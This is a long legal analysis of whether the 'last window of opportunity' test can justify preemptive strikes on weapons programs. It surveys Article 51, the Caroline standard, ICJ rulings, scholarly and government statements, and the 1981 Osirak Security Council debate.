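# Imminence and the "last window" argument in strikes on weapons programs

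## The law on self-defence before an attack, and how a customary rule is proved

A state that bombs another state's weapons program before any attack has come must explain why it could not wait. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. In 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear facilities in Iran. A state might argue that it was about to lose its last chance to act, because the other side would soon finish the weapon or move the work too deep underground to reach. Lawyers call the legal form of this argument the last-window test, under which an attack counts as imminent when the defender is about to lose its last effective chance to stop it, even if the attack is far off. The same reasoning could in principle apply to other programs that governments come to fear, such as the development of advanced artificial intelligence, which may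 not involve a facility that outsiders can monitor as they would a reactor.

Whether the argument is good law depends partly on a treaty, the Charter of the United Nations, and partly on customary law. Customary law is unwritten and forms from the general practice of states together with their belief that the practice is law (opinio juris). Most of the dispute is about custom, because the Charter's text on self-defence is short and states have never amended it.

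### Articles 2(4) and 51

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or "political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the organisation's purposes. The Charter has two main exceptions.

One exception to the UN Charter's ban on force is action by the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. Under Article 39 the Council may find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and under Article 42 it may then use armed force if it considers milder measures inadequate. A threat is enough, even if no attack has taken place. The Charter therefore allows force against a danger that is still growing, but it leaves that decision to the Council. Approval needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so a state that expects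 a veto will look for a right to use force without the Council.

That right is in Article 51, under which a member keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or together with other states, if "an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack. An armed attack is a grave use of force, and lesser uses do not trigger the right. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses it must report to the Council immediately, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter.

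Two phrases in Article 51 support different readings. If the right of self-defence is "inherent", it existed before 1945, and the drafters may have meant to keep all of it, including any right states then had to strike an attacker who was about to attack. The chapter *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, in a book on the inherent right, reaches that conclusion from the drafting record. Others read "if an armed attack occurs" as a condition, so that a state has no right of self-defence without an attack. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states, took this view in 2019, when its ministers called Article 51 restrictive and opposed any rewriting or reinterpretation of it.

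A UN panel on security threats used similar words after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Leopold von Carlowitz, who had been counsel to Iran before the International Court of Justice, quotes its statement that "we do not favour the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". The panel believed that existing law already allowed force against an imminent attack and objected to going further, so two bodies that both refuse to reinterpret the article can still disagree about what it means.

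### The Caroline

Lawyers who accept a right to strike first usually trace its limits to a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, rebels held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used the steamer Caroline to supply them. A British force crossed the river at night, boarded the Caroline at its mooring on the New York shore, set it on fire and cut it loose above Niagara Falls. At least one American died. The dispute had nearly faded when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, in 1840 and charged him with murder over the raid.

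Daniel Webster became Secretary of State in 1841 and said Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the principle in 1842, argued that the facts satisfied it, and regretted that Britain had not apologised sooner. Webster let the matter drop. A pamphlet of their letters, held in MDAH's *Stone Collection* at the Mississippi state archives, has as its headings McLeod's case, the revolt aboard the slave ship Creole, and the British navy's impressment of American sailors. The rule for all states was a by-product of the two men's work to settle grievances between their countries.

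This history is one reason to doubt the formula's authority. In 1842 no treaty banned war in general, and Webster was discussing when a state could excuse a raid into a country it was at peace with. The rebels were already under arms and the Caroline was already supplying them, so the raid was hardly anticipatory. Letters between two governments also do not establish a general practice of states.

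The answer to these doubts is that later lawyers and governments used the Caroline formula. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on it in 1946 when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, finds "widespread consensus among scholars and States" behind this form of self-defence. In *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law*, on the blog Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller calls it debatable whether the Caroline standard is law, though he allows that custom may extend that far. If the formula is binding today, it is because of what states have done with it since 1945, which must be shown with evidence.

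### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Three requirements come up in every argument about a first strike.

Necessity means that force is the only adequate means left, because peaceful means have failed or are bound to fail. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) takes Webster's "no choice of means" to mean that diplomacy must be unavailable or exhausted. Its author had helped draft letters to the Security Council on uses of force.

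Proportionality means that the response is no larger than the defender needs to stop the attack. In the law on how armies fight, the same word concerns harm to civilians. A strike must comply with both sets of rules, so a state with a lawful reason for going to war can still break the law in how it fights.

Imminence is the requirement that an attack not yet begun be about to happen. It is ordinarily understood as a matter of time. Webster's sentence combines it with necessity, since "no moment for deliberation" concerns time and "no choice of means" concerns the alternatives. A last-window claim depends on this combination. The defender argues that an attack is imminent because there will be no later chance to stop it, even if the enemy could not launch it for a year. Critics reply that the defender has shown, at most, that waiting is dangerous, and has not addressed when the attack would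 come or whether it would come at all.

### Three positions on timing

The strictest position allows force only once an armed attack has begun. It follows the text of Article 51 closely and gives governments the least room to invent a threat. Critics usually object that it makes a state wait to be attacked before it can respond. Heller, who opposes the last-window test, concedes in Opinio Juris that there is a strong case that the strict rule is too narrow in an age of hypersonic missiles, but he adds that a rule can be absurd and still be the law.

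A wider position allows anticipatory self-defence, which is force used to stop an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. For example, a country may strike first if its neighbour has massed its bombers and ordered them to take off. This position is the Caroline standard as most lawyers now use it. The United States has endorsed it, as Just Security notes, and so have other states.

The broadest position would allow preventive force, which is used against a threat that may mature later, when no attack is imminent. Its supporters argue that a state that waits for a nuclear attack may not survive to defend itself. Opponents worry that states will honestly misjudge an adversary's intentions, and worry even more that they will use the threat as a pretext. The more distant the predicted attack, the harder it is to check whether the threat is real. Governments have tended to avoid claiming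 a right to preventive force. According to Just Security, the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory, and in 2003 it based the invasion of Iraq on Iraq's material breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

Anticipatory force stops an attack that someone is about to carry out, while preventive force removes an ability that someone might one day use. A strike on a half-built reactor naturally counts as preventive. Defenders of the last-window test want to reclassify some such strikes as anticipatory by widening the meaning of "imminent", and their critics answer that this relabels the strikes without changing the facts.

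Old statements are hard to interpret because their terms are ambiguous. Heller and Tsagourias report that "pre-emptive" is a common name for force against an imminent attack, but the Non-Aligned ministers, in the same 2019 text, condemned "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack" without defining it. To know what a government accepted or rejected, a reader has to look at the facts it was discussing.

### What the International Court of Justice has decided

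The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has dealt with self-defence in several cases. It did not rule in any of the four below on whether a state may strike before an attack.

Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States replied that it was defending El Salvador. The International Court of Justice (1986) noted in paragraph 194 that both sides relied only on self-defence against an attack that had already occurred. Neither had raised the lawfulness of responding to an imminent threat, so the Court "expresses no view on that issue". Under paragraph 195, individual self-defence depends on the state "having been the victim of an armed attack". Tsagourias cites that paragraph in Articles of War as support for the strict position. The support is weak, because the judges had reserved the question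 of imminent attack one paragraph earlier and are unlikely to have decided it in the next.

The same passage is more useful on what counts as an armed attack. Sending armed bands across a border can be one if the scale is large enough, but giving rebels weapons or logistical help is not, though it may break other rules. If supplying weapons for use in a current war is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how building a weapon could be one in itself. A state that strikes a weapons program therefore has to base its self-defence claim on a future attack.

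In the 1990s the General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The International Court of Justice (1996) answered that Articles 2(4) and 51 apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon, and that every act of self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. It added in paragraph 96 that every state has a fundamental right to survive and may therefore defend itself under Article 51 when its existence is in danger. In paragraph 97 it said it could not decide definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake.

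Tsagourias uses paragraph 96 of the Court's opinion to argue that a state facing a nuclear threat may use force before it is attacked. The passage does not support that conclusion, because the Court tied the right of survival to Article 51, whose meaning is the point in dispute. Paragraph 97 concerns which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not how early it may act. A state that strikes first could cite paragraph 48, where the Court said that possession of nuclear weapons may justify an inference that the owner is prepared to use them. But the Court was discussing deterrence there, and a state with an unfinished program does not yet possess the weapon.

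Of the four decisions, the Oil Platforms judgment is the most useful on proof. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag, and in April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the USS Samuel B. Roberts. The United States blamed Iran both times and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Because the United States relied on attacks that had already happened, the question of timing did not arise. The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence and found that the United States had not met it. Satellite pictures were not clear enough, and a witness who had seen the missile pass overhead gave his statement ten years later. Mines found near the warship had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They also repeated an earlier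 warning that many reports of a fact may all come from one source.

The United States argued that a clause in its 1955 treaty with Iran gave it some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court answered from the general law of self-defence, under which the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. The United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping but never about military activity on the platforms, which did not suggest that it had thought attacking them necessary. American forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The Court found the response disproportionate because a single ship had been damaged and nobody killed, while the United States had carried out a wide operation against Iranian warships, aircraft and oil platforms.

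A government making a last-window claim would have difficulty persuading judges who took this view. The court found matching serial numbers insufficient evidence in a case about a past attack, and the government would be relying on intelligence about an attack that had not yet happened. Its sincere belief that time was running out would not settle the matter.

The last of the four cases concerned Uganda, whose troops had entered the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the late 1990s. The International Court of Justice (2005) held that Uganda had broken the ban on force even if it had no wish to overthrow the Congolese president and was securing towns and airports because of "its perceived security needs". The judges called the intervention a grave violation of Article 2(4) because of its scale and duration. The ruling is relevant to any state that justifies force solely on the ground that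 it felt unsafe. However, a long ground occupation differs greatly from one night of bombing, and the ruling does not establish how to distinguish imminent threats from later ones.

### How to prove a customary rule

The courts have not settled whether a state may strike first, so the answer has to come from custom. The Nicaragua judgment is also a good guide to how lawyers prove custom. A United States reservation prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter as a treaty, so they had to work out what custom required. They found that the Charter and custom overlapped on the use of force but were not identical.

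The International Court of Justice looked for both state practice and opinio juris, the acceptance of that practice as law. States may declare a rule in speeches and resolutions, but the judges must still find that practice confirms it. Practice alone is also insufficient, because states do many things out of convenience or because they can. The practice can be imperfect, as long as states generally follow the rule and generally treat departures from it as breaches.

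This method determines how much weight each kind of evidence about a strike carries. The striking state's own explanation comes first, and its wording matters a great deal. The Court held that a state confirms the existing rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, whether or not the facts support it. A government that bombs a reactor and insists that an attack was imminent therefore adds to the evidence that imminence is required. If the state asserts a new right or an unprecedented exception, its claim might help to change the law, but only if other states share it in principle. If it gives only policy reasons, the strike proves little about the law, because the Court refused to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward. A missing Article 51 letter may also count, as a sign that the state was not itself convinced that it was acting in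 self-defence.

A last-window claim is hard to place on this scale. The claimant uses the existing term, imminence, and so appears to stay within the rule. But if most states take imminence to mean that an attack is close in time, the claimant is asking for a wider exception and needs their agreement.

This is why protests matter so much. In the Nicaragua case, the judges looked for legal belief both in the states that act and in "other States in a position to react". A government that condemns a strike as illegal helps to keep the rule as it is, and its reasons may show where it thinks the limit lies. If it objects only that the strike was unwise, that is weaker evidence of its view of the law. Silence is weaker still, because it counts as acceptance (acquiescence) only where the circumstances called for a protest.

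Scholars' writings carry the least weight. The Court's Statute lists the work of leading jurists as a subsidiary means of determining what the law is. Scholars can collect state practice and argue about its meaning, but their articles in favour of a test do not count as state practice.

Tsagourias and Heller disagree partly about how to count states' views. Tsagourias, in Articles of War, names Britain, Australia and the United States as having adopted a contextual reading of imminence, and argues against dismissing their views merely because other states have not stated theirs. Heller replies in Opinio Juris that a few states' position can be set aside unless the rest have acquiesced, and that the 120 Non-Aligned states have objected. Heller has the stronger argument on method, but his count is less reliable than it seems. The texts he quotes reject, in general terms, "pre-emptive attack"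 and any rereading of Article 51, and a movement's joint declaration is an imprecise record of what each member believes. The Court advised "all due caution" in deducing opinio juris from states' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions. Those governments' responses to actual bombings are better evidence.

### The operations

- **June 1981:** Israel bombs the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, Iraq.
- **September 2007:** Israel bombs a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria.
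- **June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran from 13 June in Operation Rising Lion, and the United States bombs Iranian nuclear facilities later that month in Operation Midnight Hammer.
- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel attack Iran on 28 February; the American name for the campaign is Operation Epic Fury.

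## Statements of the last-window test by scholars and governments

Lawyers and governments wrote the main statements of the last-window test between 2002 and 2017, and most of them were thinking about terrorists. In 2025 Israel and some of its defenders applied the same language to a state's weapons program. How far the older statements support that use depends on their wording and on which enemy each author had in mind.

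### The 2002 strategy and Schmitt's article

President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy in September 2002. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, covered terrorists and "rogue states" and named Iraq and North Korea. The administration acknowledged that lawyers had usually allowed a first strike only against an imminent threat, most often a visible mobilisation of forces. But it wrote that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat" because the new adversaries would rely on weapons that they could hide easily and use without warning. It argued that the case for acting early grew stronger as the threat grew, even if nobody knew when or where the attack would come.

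The 2002 US National Security Strategy deals directly with other states' weapons, which few later government statements do, but it does not contain a last-window test. The administration argued from the size of the danger and did not ask whether the United States would have another chance to act. Bush had told West Point graduates that June, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." A government could say that in almost any year of a weapons program. The strategy's statement that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat" also reads more like a proposal to change the law than a description of what other states had accepted.

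Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at a defence studies centre in Germany, argued in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003) that a first strike is lawful only in "the last possible window of opportunity", against an attacker who has "irrevocably committed itself". He saw a conflict between the purpose of self-defence, which is to let a state survive when the rest of the world would respond too late, and that of the imminence requirement, which is to give peaceful means as long as possible to work. He argued that acting at the last moment when defence would still succeed serves both purposes. Schmitt used the strategy as an illustration and declined to judge the case for war in Iraq.

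Schmitt allows a state to strike first only if the attack it faces is nearly certain, it has exhausted the peaceful alternatives beyond reasonable doubt, and it uses no more force than its defense requires. Those alternatives include the Security Council, so the state must be sure that the Council will fail to act or that Council action would not work.

Schmitt's footnotes show that the underlying disagreement is much older than 2002. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that the danger must be "immediate and imminent in point of time". The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a state may forestall a danger in proportion to how probable and serious it is. Williams, Lyons and Neuwirth responded to the 2002 strategy with a test close to Schmitt's. They required certainty of attack, an opportunity for successful pre-emption, and the failure of peaceful multilateral efforts.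 Their test is looser on timing because the opportunity need not be the last one.

Schmitt later reduced his test to three elements, which he listed in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025) as "intent, capability, last opportunity." He wrote that a strike lacking any of the three is preventive, and unlawful without the Security Council's approval. The capability element is hard to apply to weapons programs because a state still building a weapon cannot yet attack with it. Schmitt suggested in the same post that, for nuclear weapons, it might be enough that the adversary was likely to acquire the capability in the near term.

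### Two dates

The older standard, which lawyers trace to the Caroline affair, depends on whether the defender expects an attack soon, while the last-window test depends on whether the defender will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively.

W, the last date on which a strike could prevent an attack, cannot fall later than A, the date of the attack. When a neighbour's bombers are about to take off, the two dates almost coincide, so both the imminence test and the last-window test allow a strike. If both dates are years away, neither test allows one. When W is close and A is distant, only the last-window test allows a strike. On timing alone, that test is therefore the wider of the two, because it also allows a strike whenever the imminence test does, unless the chance to prevent the attack has already gone.

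Suppose country N is building a nuclear weapon in a workshop above ground. Its neighbour D learns that in three weeks N will move the work to a tunnel that D's bombs cannot reach. N will need three years to finish the weapon and be ready to use it. D may not strike under the older standard, because an attack three years away is not near, but it meets the timing requirement of the last-window test and has three weeks to act.

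The dispute is about the 153 weeks between the two dates. D believes it could only watch the danger grow during that time, while a critic would point out that N's government might fall, its engineers might fail, inspectors might get in, or the Security Council might act. If D strikes now, nobody will find out who was right. Schmitt's original conditions ought to rule out most cases like this one, since few governments can be nearly certain of what another government will do in three years.

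The capability element also makes the test depend on A again. If D may strike only once N is able to attack, D has no case, because N will not be able to attack until after W has passed. If it is enough that N will probably acquire the weapon in the near term, the answer depends on how long "near-term" is. In Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller asks whether it means a week, a month or a year. Three years would be a generous reading. A last-window claim against an unfinished weapon therefore needs some limit on A, and Schmitt did not give a figure.

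W also depends on the defender's own weapons. Suppose another neighbour, P, faces the same danger from N but owns bombs that can break into the tunnel. P's last chance to strike will come when N finishes the weapon and hides it, perhaps two and a half years from now. D may therefore strike this month while P must wait, even though N has behaved the same way towards both countries and will be ready to attack both on the same day. Schmitt accepts this result, writing that "Weak States may lawfully act sooner than strong ones" when they face identical threats, because weak states are at greater risk as time passes.

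The rule makes some sense, because whether force is necessary has always depended partly on what else the defender could do, and a country with few options runs out of them sooner. But it has odd effects. N cannot tell when it has become a lawful target unless it knows what is in each neighbour's arsenal. D can bring its own deadline forward by choosing not to buy heavier bombs. N brings the deadline forward by digging, which a country might also do simply because it feared an air raid. And if P would be willing to help D later, D's last chance to act alone is not the last chance for the two of them together, so a strict reading of necessity would oblige D to ask P for help.

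### The Chatham House Principles

Chatham House, a research institute in London, then tried to state the law in general terms. It sent a questionnaire to a small number of lawyers and scholars of international relations and drew up principles after discussing their answers. Wilmshurst (2005) published these in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, cautioning that they did not necessarily represent the views of every participant.

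The principles cover attacks by states as well as by terrorists, and W is central to them. Wilmshurst wrote that imminence cannot be a matter of time alone, and that a state may use force "only when any further delay would result in an inability" to defend itself effectively. Under this wording, a closing window is a necessary but not sufficient condition for using force, and a state that still has time must use it for something else.

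Wilmshurst argues that international law gives states no right to respond to threats that "have not yet crystallized". She says there must be an "irreversible emergency". Her main objection is that if a state bombs a threat that never materialised, nobody can judge afterwards whether the strike was lawful. She also holds that possessing weapons of mass destruction does not justify a strike unless there is also a hostile intent to use them.

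The commentary is less strict in places. Wilmshurst listed several factors a state may consider, including whether the adversary has such a weapon or "merely" the parts for one, the threatened state's location, and whether the adversary has attacked before. She also included the difficulty of reading an adversary's intentions and the catastrophic consequences of misreading them. A government planning to strike a half-built reactor could quote those lines, but it would have to leave out the ones about threats that have not crystallised. On the principles as a whole, D would probably lose its case against N.

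### The government statements on terrorists

Later official statements were narrower. In a March 2012 speech, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at Northwestern University School of Law*, Holder (2012) explained when the United States could lawfully kill one of its citizens abroad who had become a senior leader of al-Qaeda. He argued that judging whether such a person posed an imminent threat included "considerations of the relevant window of opportunity to act" and of the harm to civilians if the government missed that window. He also argued that al-Qaeda's leaders were always planning attacks and did not wear uniforms or mass their forces before attacking.

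In Articles of War, Schmitt cites Holder's speech as a sign that his test had "found traction in U.S. legal policy". The speech is weak evidence about when one state may bomb another, because Holder was describing what the American Constitution requires before the government kills a citizen, and he believed the country was already at war with the group.

Daniel Bethlehem had been the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser until 2011 and had taken part in the Chatham House discussions. Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, proposed sixteen principles, all of them about attacks by non-state actors, meaning armed groups rather than governments. Principle 8 has become the usual reference on imminence. It requires a state to consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

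- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack and of the harm;
- the likelihood of other opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

A state need not know where an attack will come or exactly what form it will take, if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that the attack is imminent. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter of an Oxford handbook, defines anticipatory self-defence more strictly, requiring virtual certainty that an attack will happen and about its time, its place and who will carry it out.

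Principle 8 is not a last-window test, because no factor decides the matter alone. The first factor includes immediacy, so A remains part of the assessment. The last factor concerns W, but Bethlehem was also asking whether a later strike would hurt fewer people. He wrote that his principles "do not reflect a settled view of any state". He had discussed the subject with government and military lawyers from several countries, and published the principles to start a wider debate.

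In *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign*, Egan (2016), speaking as the State Department's legal adviser, listed Bethlehem's factors among those the United States considers before "the initial use of force against a particular non-State actor". In January 2017, Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, endorsed applying them to attacks by non-state actors. In *The modern law of self-defence* (UK Attorney General, 2017), he turned the factors into questions that ministers ask before a strike, including how certain the attack is, how soon it could come, how large it would be, and whether this could be "our last clear opportunity to take action".

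That question is the closest any British statement comes to the last-window test. Later in the speech, Wright set a limit that supporters of the test seldom quote, saying it was "absolutely not the position of the UK Government" that a state may use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Bush had argued almost the reverse at West Point. Lord Goldsmith, an earlier Attorney General whom Bethlehem quotes at length, had drawn a similar limit in 2004, when he told the House of Lords that the law allows force against an imminent attack but not against "a threat that is more remote". But he added that the meaning of "imminent" would develop to meet new threats, and gave terrorism as his example.

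Australia's Attorney-General followed in April 2017 with a lecture, *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law* (Brandis, 2017). *Attorney-General George Brandis outlines Australia's position at international law* (2017), a summary in the ILA Reporter, shows that he too was concerned with non-state actors, and with terrorism and cyber attacks in particular. According to Just Security, Brandis meant his remarks to complement Wright's and reflect a similar approach.

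The three governments did not reach their views independently. Egan and Wright both took their lists from Bethlehem, Wright also cited Egan, and Brandis aligned himself with Wright. The three countries' attorneys general had also discussed imminence with those of Canada and New Zealand at a meeting in Washington in February 2016. Wright reported that they agreed to keep talking, which falls short of a common position.

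### Whether the reasoning carries over to weapons programs

The case for applying these statements to states is that a nuclear missile, like a terrorist bomb, may arrive with little warning, and it could do far more harm. The 2002 strategy and the Chatham House Principles both cover terrorists and hostile states under one heading. Nicholas Tsagourias makes this argument in Articles of War, where he quotes Principle 8 in full and applies it to Iran, but he does not mention that Bethlehem wrote it for non-state actors.

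Weapons programs differ greatly from terrorist groups, however. A group like al-Qaeda has usually attacked already and intends to attack again, so only the timing is uncertain. With a weapons program, a government must also show that the other state will finish the weapon and has decided to use it. A terrorist leader who leaves a house tonight may not be seen again for years, while a reactor stays where it is, even if its owner can later build another deeper underground. States are also easier to deter because they have territory and cities to lose, and others can put pressure on them through embassies and inspectors. Each of these differences weakens the claim that the present chance is the last.

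American officials once saw the danger of stretching self-defence to cover another state's weapons. The nuclear missiles the Soviet Union placed in Cuba in 1962 were much further along than a half-built reactor, yet the United States chose not to justify its naval quarantine as self-defence. Schmitt quotes Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, who later wrote that if "armed attack" included threatening deployments, the decision to use force would become "essentially a question for unilateral national decision".

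### Texts on the other side

The United Nations answered the 2002 strategy with two reports. In the first, from 2004, the High-level Panel opposed rewriting Article 51 to allow force before an attack is imminent. The journal version of Wilmshurst's text, *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force*, begins with the Panel's view that the Charter, "properly understood and applied, is equal to the task". Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed in his 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*. Wilmshurst quotes its paragraph 124: "Imminent threats are fully covered by Article 51".

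Both reports count against the 2002 strategy. They are less useful against Schmitt's view, because he also claims to be dealing with imminent attacks and disagrees about how to measure imminence. Governments did not write either report, so neither is evidence of what states believe. At the World Summit that September, governments in the General Assembly did affirm that the Charter's provisions were "sufficient to address the full range of threats". But they did not comment on the meaning of Article 51, so a supporter of either view could have voted for that sentence.

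Gathii, in *Assessing Claims of a New Doctrine of Pre-emptive War*, reviewed several years of what states had done and said, and concluded that the ban on pre-emptive war still stood. France's president, Jacques Chirac, warned in September 2002 that once one nation claimed a right to preventive action, others would naturally do the same. He asked how the world would react if China used the argument against Taiwan, or India against Pakistan. His objection was more political than legal, but France is a permanent member of the Security Council and does not belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

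The Movement's 2019 declaration is the broadest text on this side. In a single sentence, reproduced by Opinio Juris, the ministers condemned both pre-emptive attack and sorting countries into "good or evil", and referred to treaties on nuclear disarmament. This sounds like a reply to Bush, who called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil" in 2002. The ministers do not seem to have had Principle 8 in mind.

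### Counting the states

Heller, writing in Opinio Juris, counts at most four states that have endorsed the last-window test: Britain, the United States, Australia and, since June 2025, Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 Non-Aligned states, which make up about 62% of the world's states. Roughly 70 states are in neither group.

The figure of four is probably too high for strikes on weapons programs. Heller describes the supporters as believing that imminence no longer has "any temporal component at all", which does not fit the official texts. American and British officials both kept the immediacy of the threat on their lists of factors, and in Wright's account ministers ask how soon the attack could come. These governments treat a closing window as one consideration among several, and they adopted that approach for armed groups.

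Britain went on to deny that a state may use force to stop a threat from emerging, so it is a doubtful supporter of any strike on an unfinished weapon. Australia took a similar approach. The United States mentioned the closing window in speeches about terrorists in 2012 and 2016, but its 2002 strategy, which concerns states' weapons, has no last-window test. That leaves Israel, whose letter to the Security Council said it attacked Iran in the "last window of opportunity". According to Heller, the letter did not specifically invoke self-defence.

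The figure of 120 is also uncertain, because ministers will often accept a negotiated text of hundreds of paragraphs even if they dislike one of them. Members' conduct has not always matched the strict reading. Pakistan defended its entry into Kashmir in 1948 as anticipatory, according to a list of precedents that Schmitt quotes, though that was before the Movement existed. In 2001 Pakistan, Oman and Saudi Arabia provided airspace or bases for the campaign in Afghanistan, which the American and British governments justified as a defence against further attacks. Their help suggests that members consider the facts of a case as well as the Movement's formula, but it does not show that they accept a first strike, because an armed attack had already taken place.

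The declaration still counts against the last-window test on either reading. If the ministers meant that a state must wait until an attack has begun, they rejected the test along with every other kind of first strike. If they meant only that nobody should widen Article 51, they also rejected it, because the test allows force earlier than the older standard does. Supporters of the test can answer this only by arguing, as Wright did of his own approach, that it merely applies existing law to new threats. That argument is easier to make about a terrorist cell with a plan than about a weapon three years from completion.

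Tsagourias's defence of the three governments' views in Articles of War has some merit, because a few states can start a change in the law and their reasoning may be worth adopting. But his argument also relies on other states' silence as a sign of acceptance, and that silence is weak evidence here. Speeches in London and Brisbane about terrorists gave Indonesia or Brazil no particular reason to protest about strikes on reactors. Wright did not expect general agreement even on terrorists. He told his audience, "We should not expect every state to agree with us", and said the concern that aggressive neighbours might abuse the law was legitimate.

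A declaration that 120 governments allowed to stand makes it very hard to claim that other states have accepted a wider exception, so Heller's argument does not require a separate legal opinion from each government.

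## The 1981 Osirak strike: an express claim and a unanimous condemnation

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. The raid killed Iraqis and a French technician. Israel announced the raid the next day, and Iraq complained to the Security Council, which met nine times on the complaint before voting on 19 June.

The debate is good evidence of customary international law because Israel openly claimed self-defence and explained why it could not wait, and dozens of governments replied knowing exactly what it had bombed.

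### Israel's claim

At the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), on 12 June, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, said that his country had exercised its "inherent right of self-defence" under both general international law and Article 51. He argued that Iraq intended to destroy Israel. Iraq had joined the wars of 1948, 1967 and 1973, had never signed an armistice, and described itself as still at war. In 1978 an Iraqi ambassador had told reporters that "the only solution is war".

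Blum also argued that Iraq would have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. In 1974 it had asked for a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed mainly to make plutonium for weapons, and it took the smaller Osirak when that request failed. It insisted on uranium fuel enriched to 93%, which is suitable for a bomb, and turned down a lower grade. The supplier had promised about 80 kilograms and delivered 12. Another 24 were due soon, which would bring the total to 36, enough for a bomb according to Blum. Alternatively, Iraq could use the reactor to make plutonium for about one bomb a year.

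He explained the timing by saying Israel had learned that the reactor would start up within weeks, and by the beginning of September at the latest. Once Osirak was running, he said, an attack on it would cover Baghdad in radioactive fallout and harm tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. He added that Israel had spared two smaller Iraqi reactors for this reason, because they were already running. Israeli aircraft could still have reached Osirak in October, but Israel would have lost the chance to bomb it without that harm.

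Blum's argument has the structure of a last-window test, though nobody used that term in 1981. He told the Council that Israel had waited until the "eleventh hour". By his account, the last date for a strike (W) was between late June and early September 1981, and the date of any nuclear attack (A) could hardly have been earlier than the mid-1980s. The gap was at least two or three years, much like the gap in the workshop and tunnel example.

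Blum said that diplomacy had failed, even though Israel had repeatedly urged the European suppliers to stop helping Iraq, asked other friendly governments to use their influence, and raised the matter in the General Assembly. He did not say that Israel had asked the Security Council to act.

He relied on scholars for his legal argument, mainly Sir Humphrey Waldock, by then President of the International Court of Justice, who had said in a 1952 lecture that the Charter could not oblige a state to let its attacker "deliver the first and perhaps fatal blow". He also quoted Derek Bowett of Cambridge, and a book in which Morton Kaplan and Nicholas Katzenbach asked whether a state must wait "until it is too late". The passages he read out all concern a state that expects to be attacked, and none mentions a reactor.

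Other delegates had cited the Caroline standard against Blum by the time he spoke at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) on 19 June. He replied that it was absurd to apply a rule from before Hiroshima to a state facing nuclear destruction. He argued that the right of self-defence had not changed but that its scope had grown with the power of weapons. He also quoted Waldock again.

An Iraqi delegate, Mr. Al-Qaysi, then read out Waldock's whole passage, which showed that Waldock, Blum's leading authority, accepted the rule Blum had just called absurd. Blum had left out the sentences in which Waldock wrote that states have an "imperative duty" to take a growing threat to the United Nations, and may act alone only if the UN fails and the attack becomes "manifestly imminent". He had also cut the condition that the attack be "imminent within the strict doctrine of the Caroline".

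On 12 June Blum presented the raid as an ordinary use of an existing right, but a week later he argued that the nuclear age had widened that right. He needed other states to accept this broader right, so their replies carry particular weight.

### The evidence about the reactor

Sigvard Eklund headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Eklund told the UN Security Council that Iraq had received about 12 kilograms of fuel for the French reactors in June 1980. By Blum's own figure, that was a third of what Iraq needed for a bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel on arrival and again in January 1981, and found none missing.

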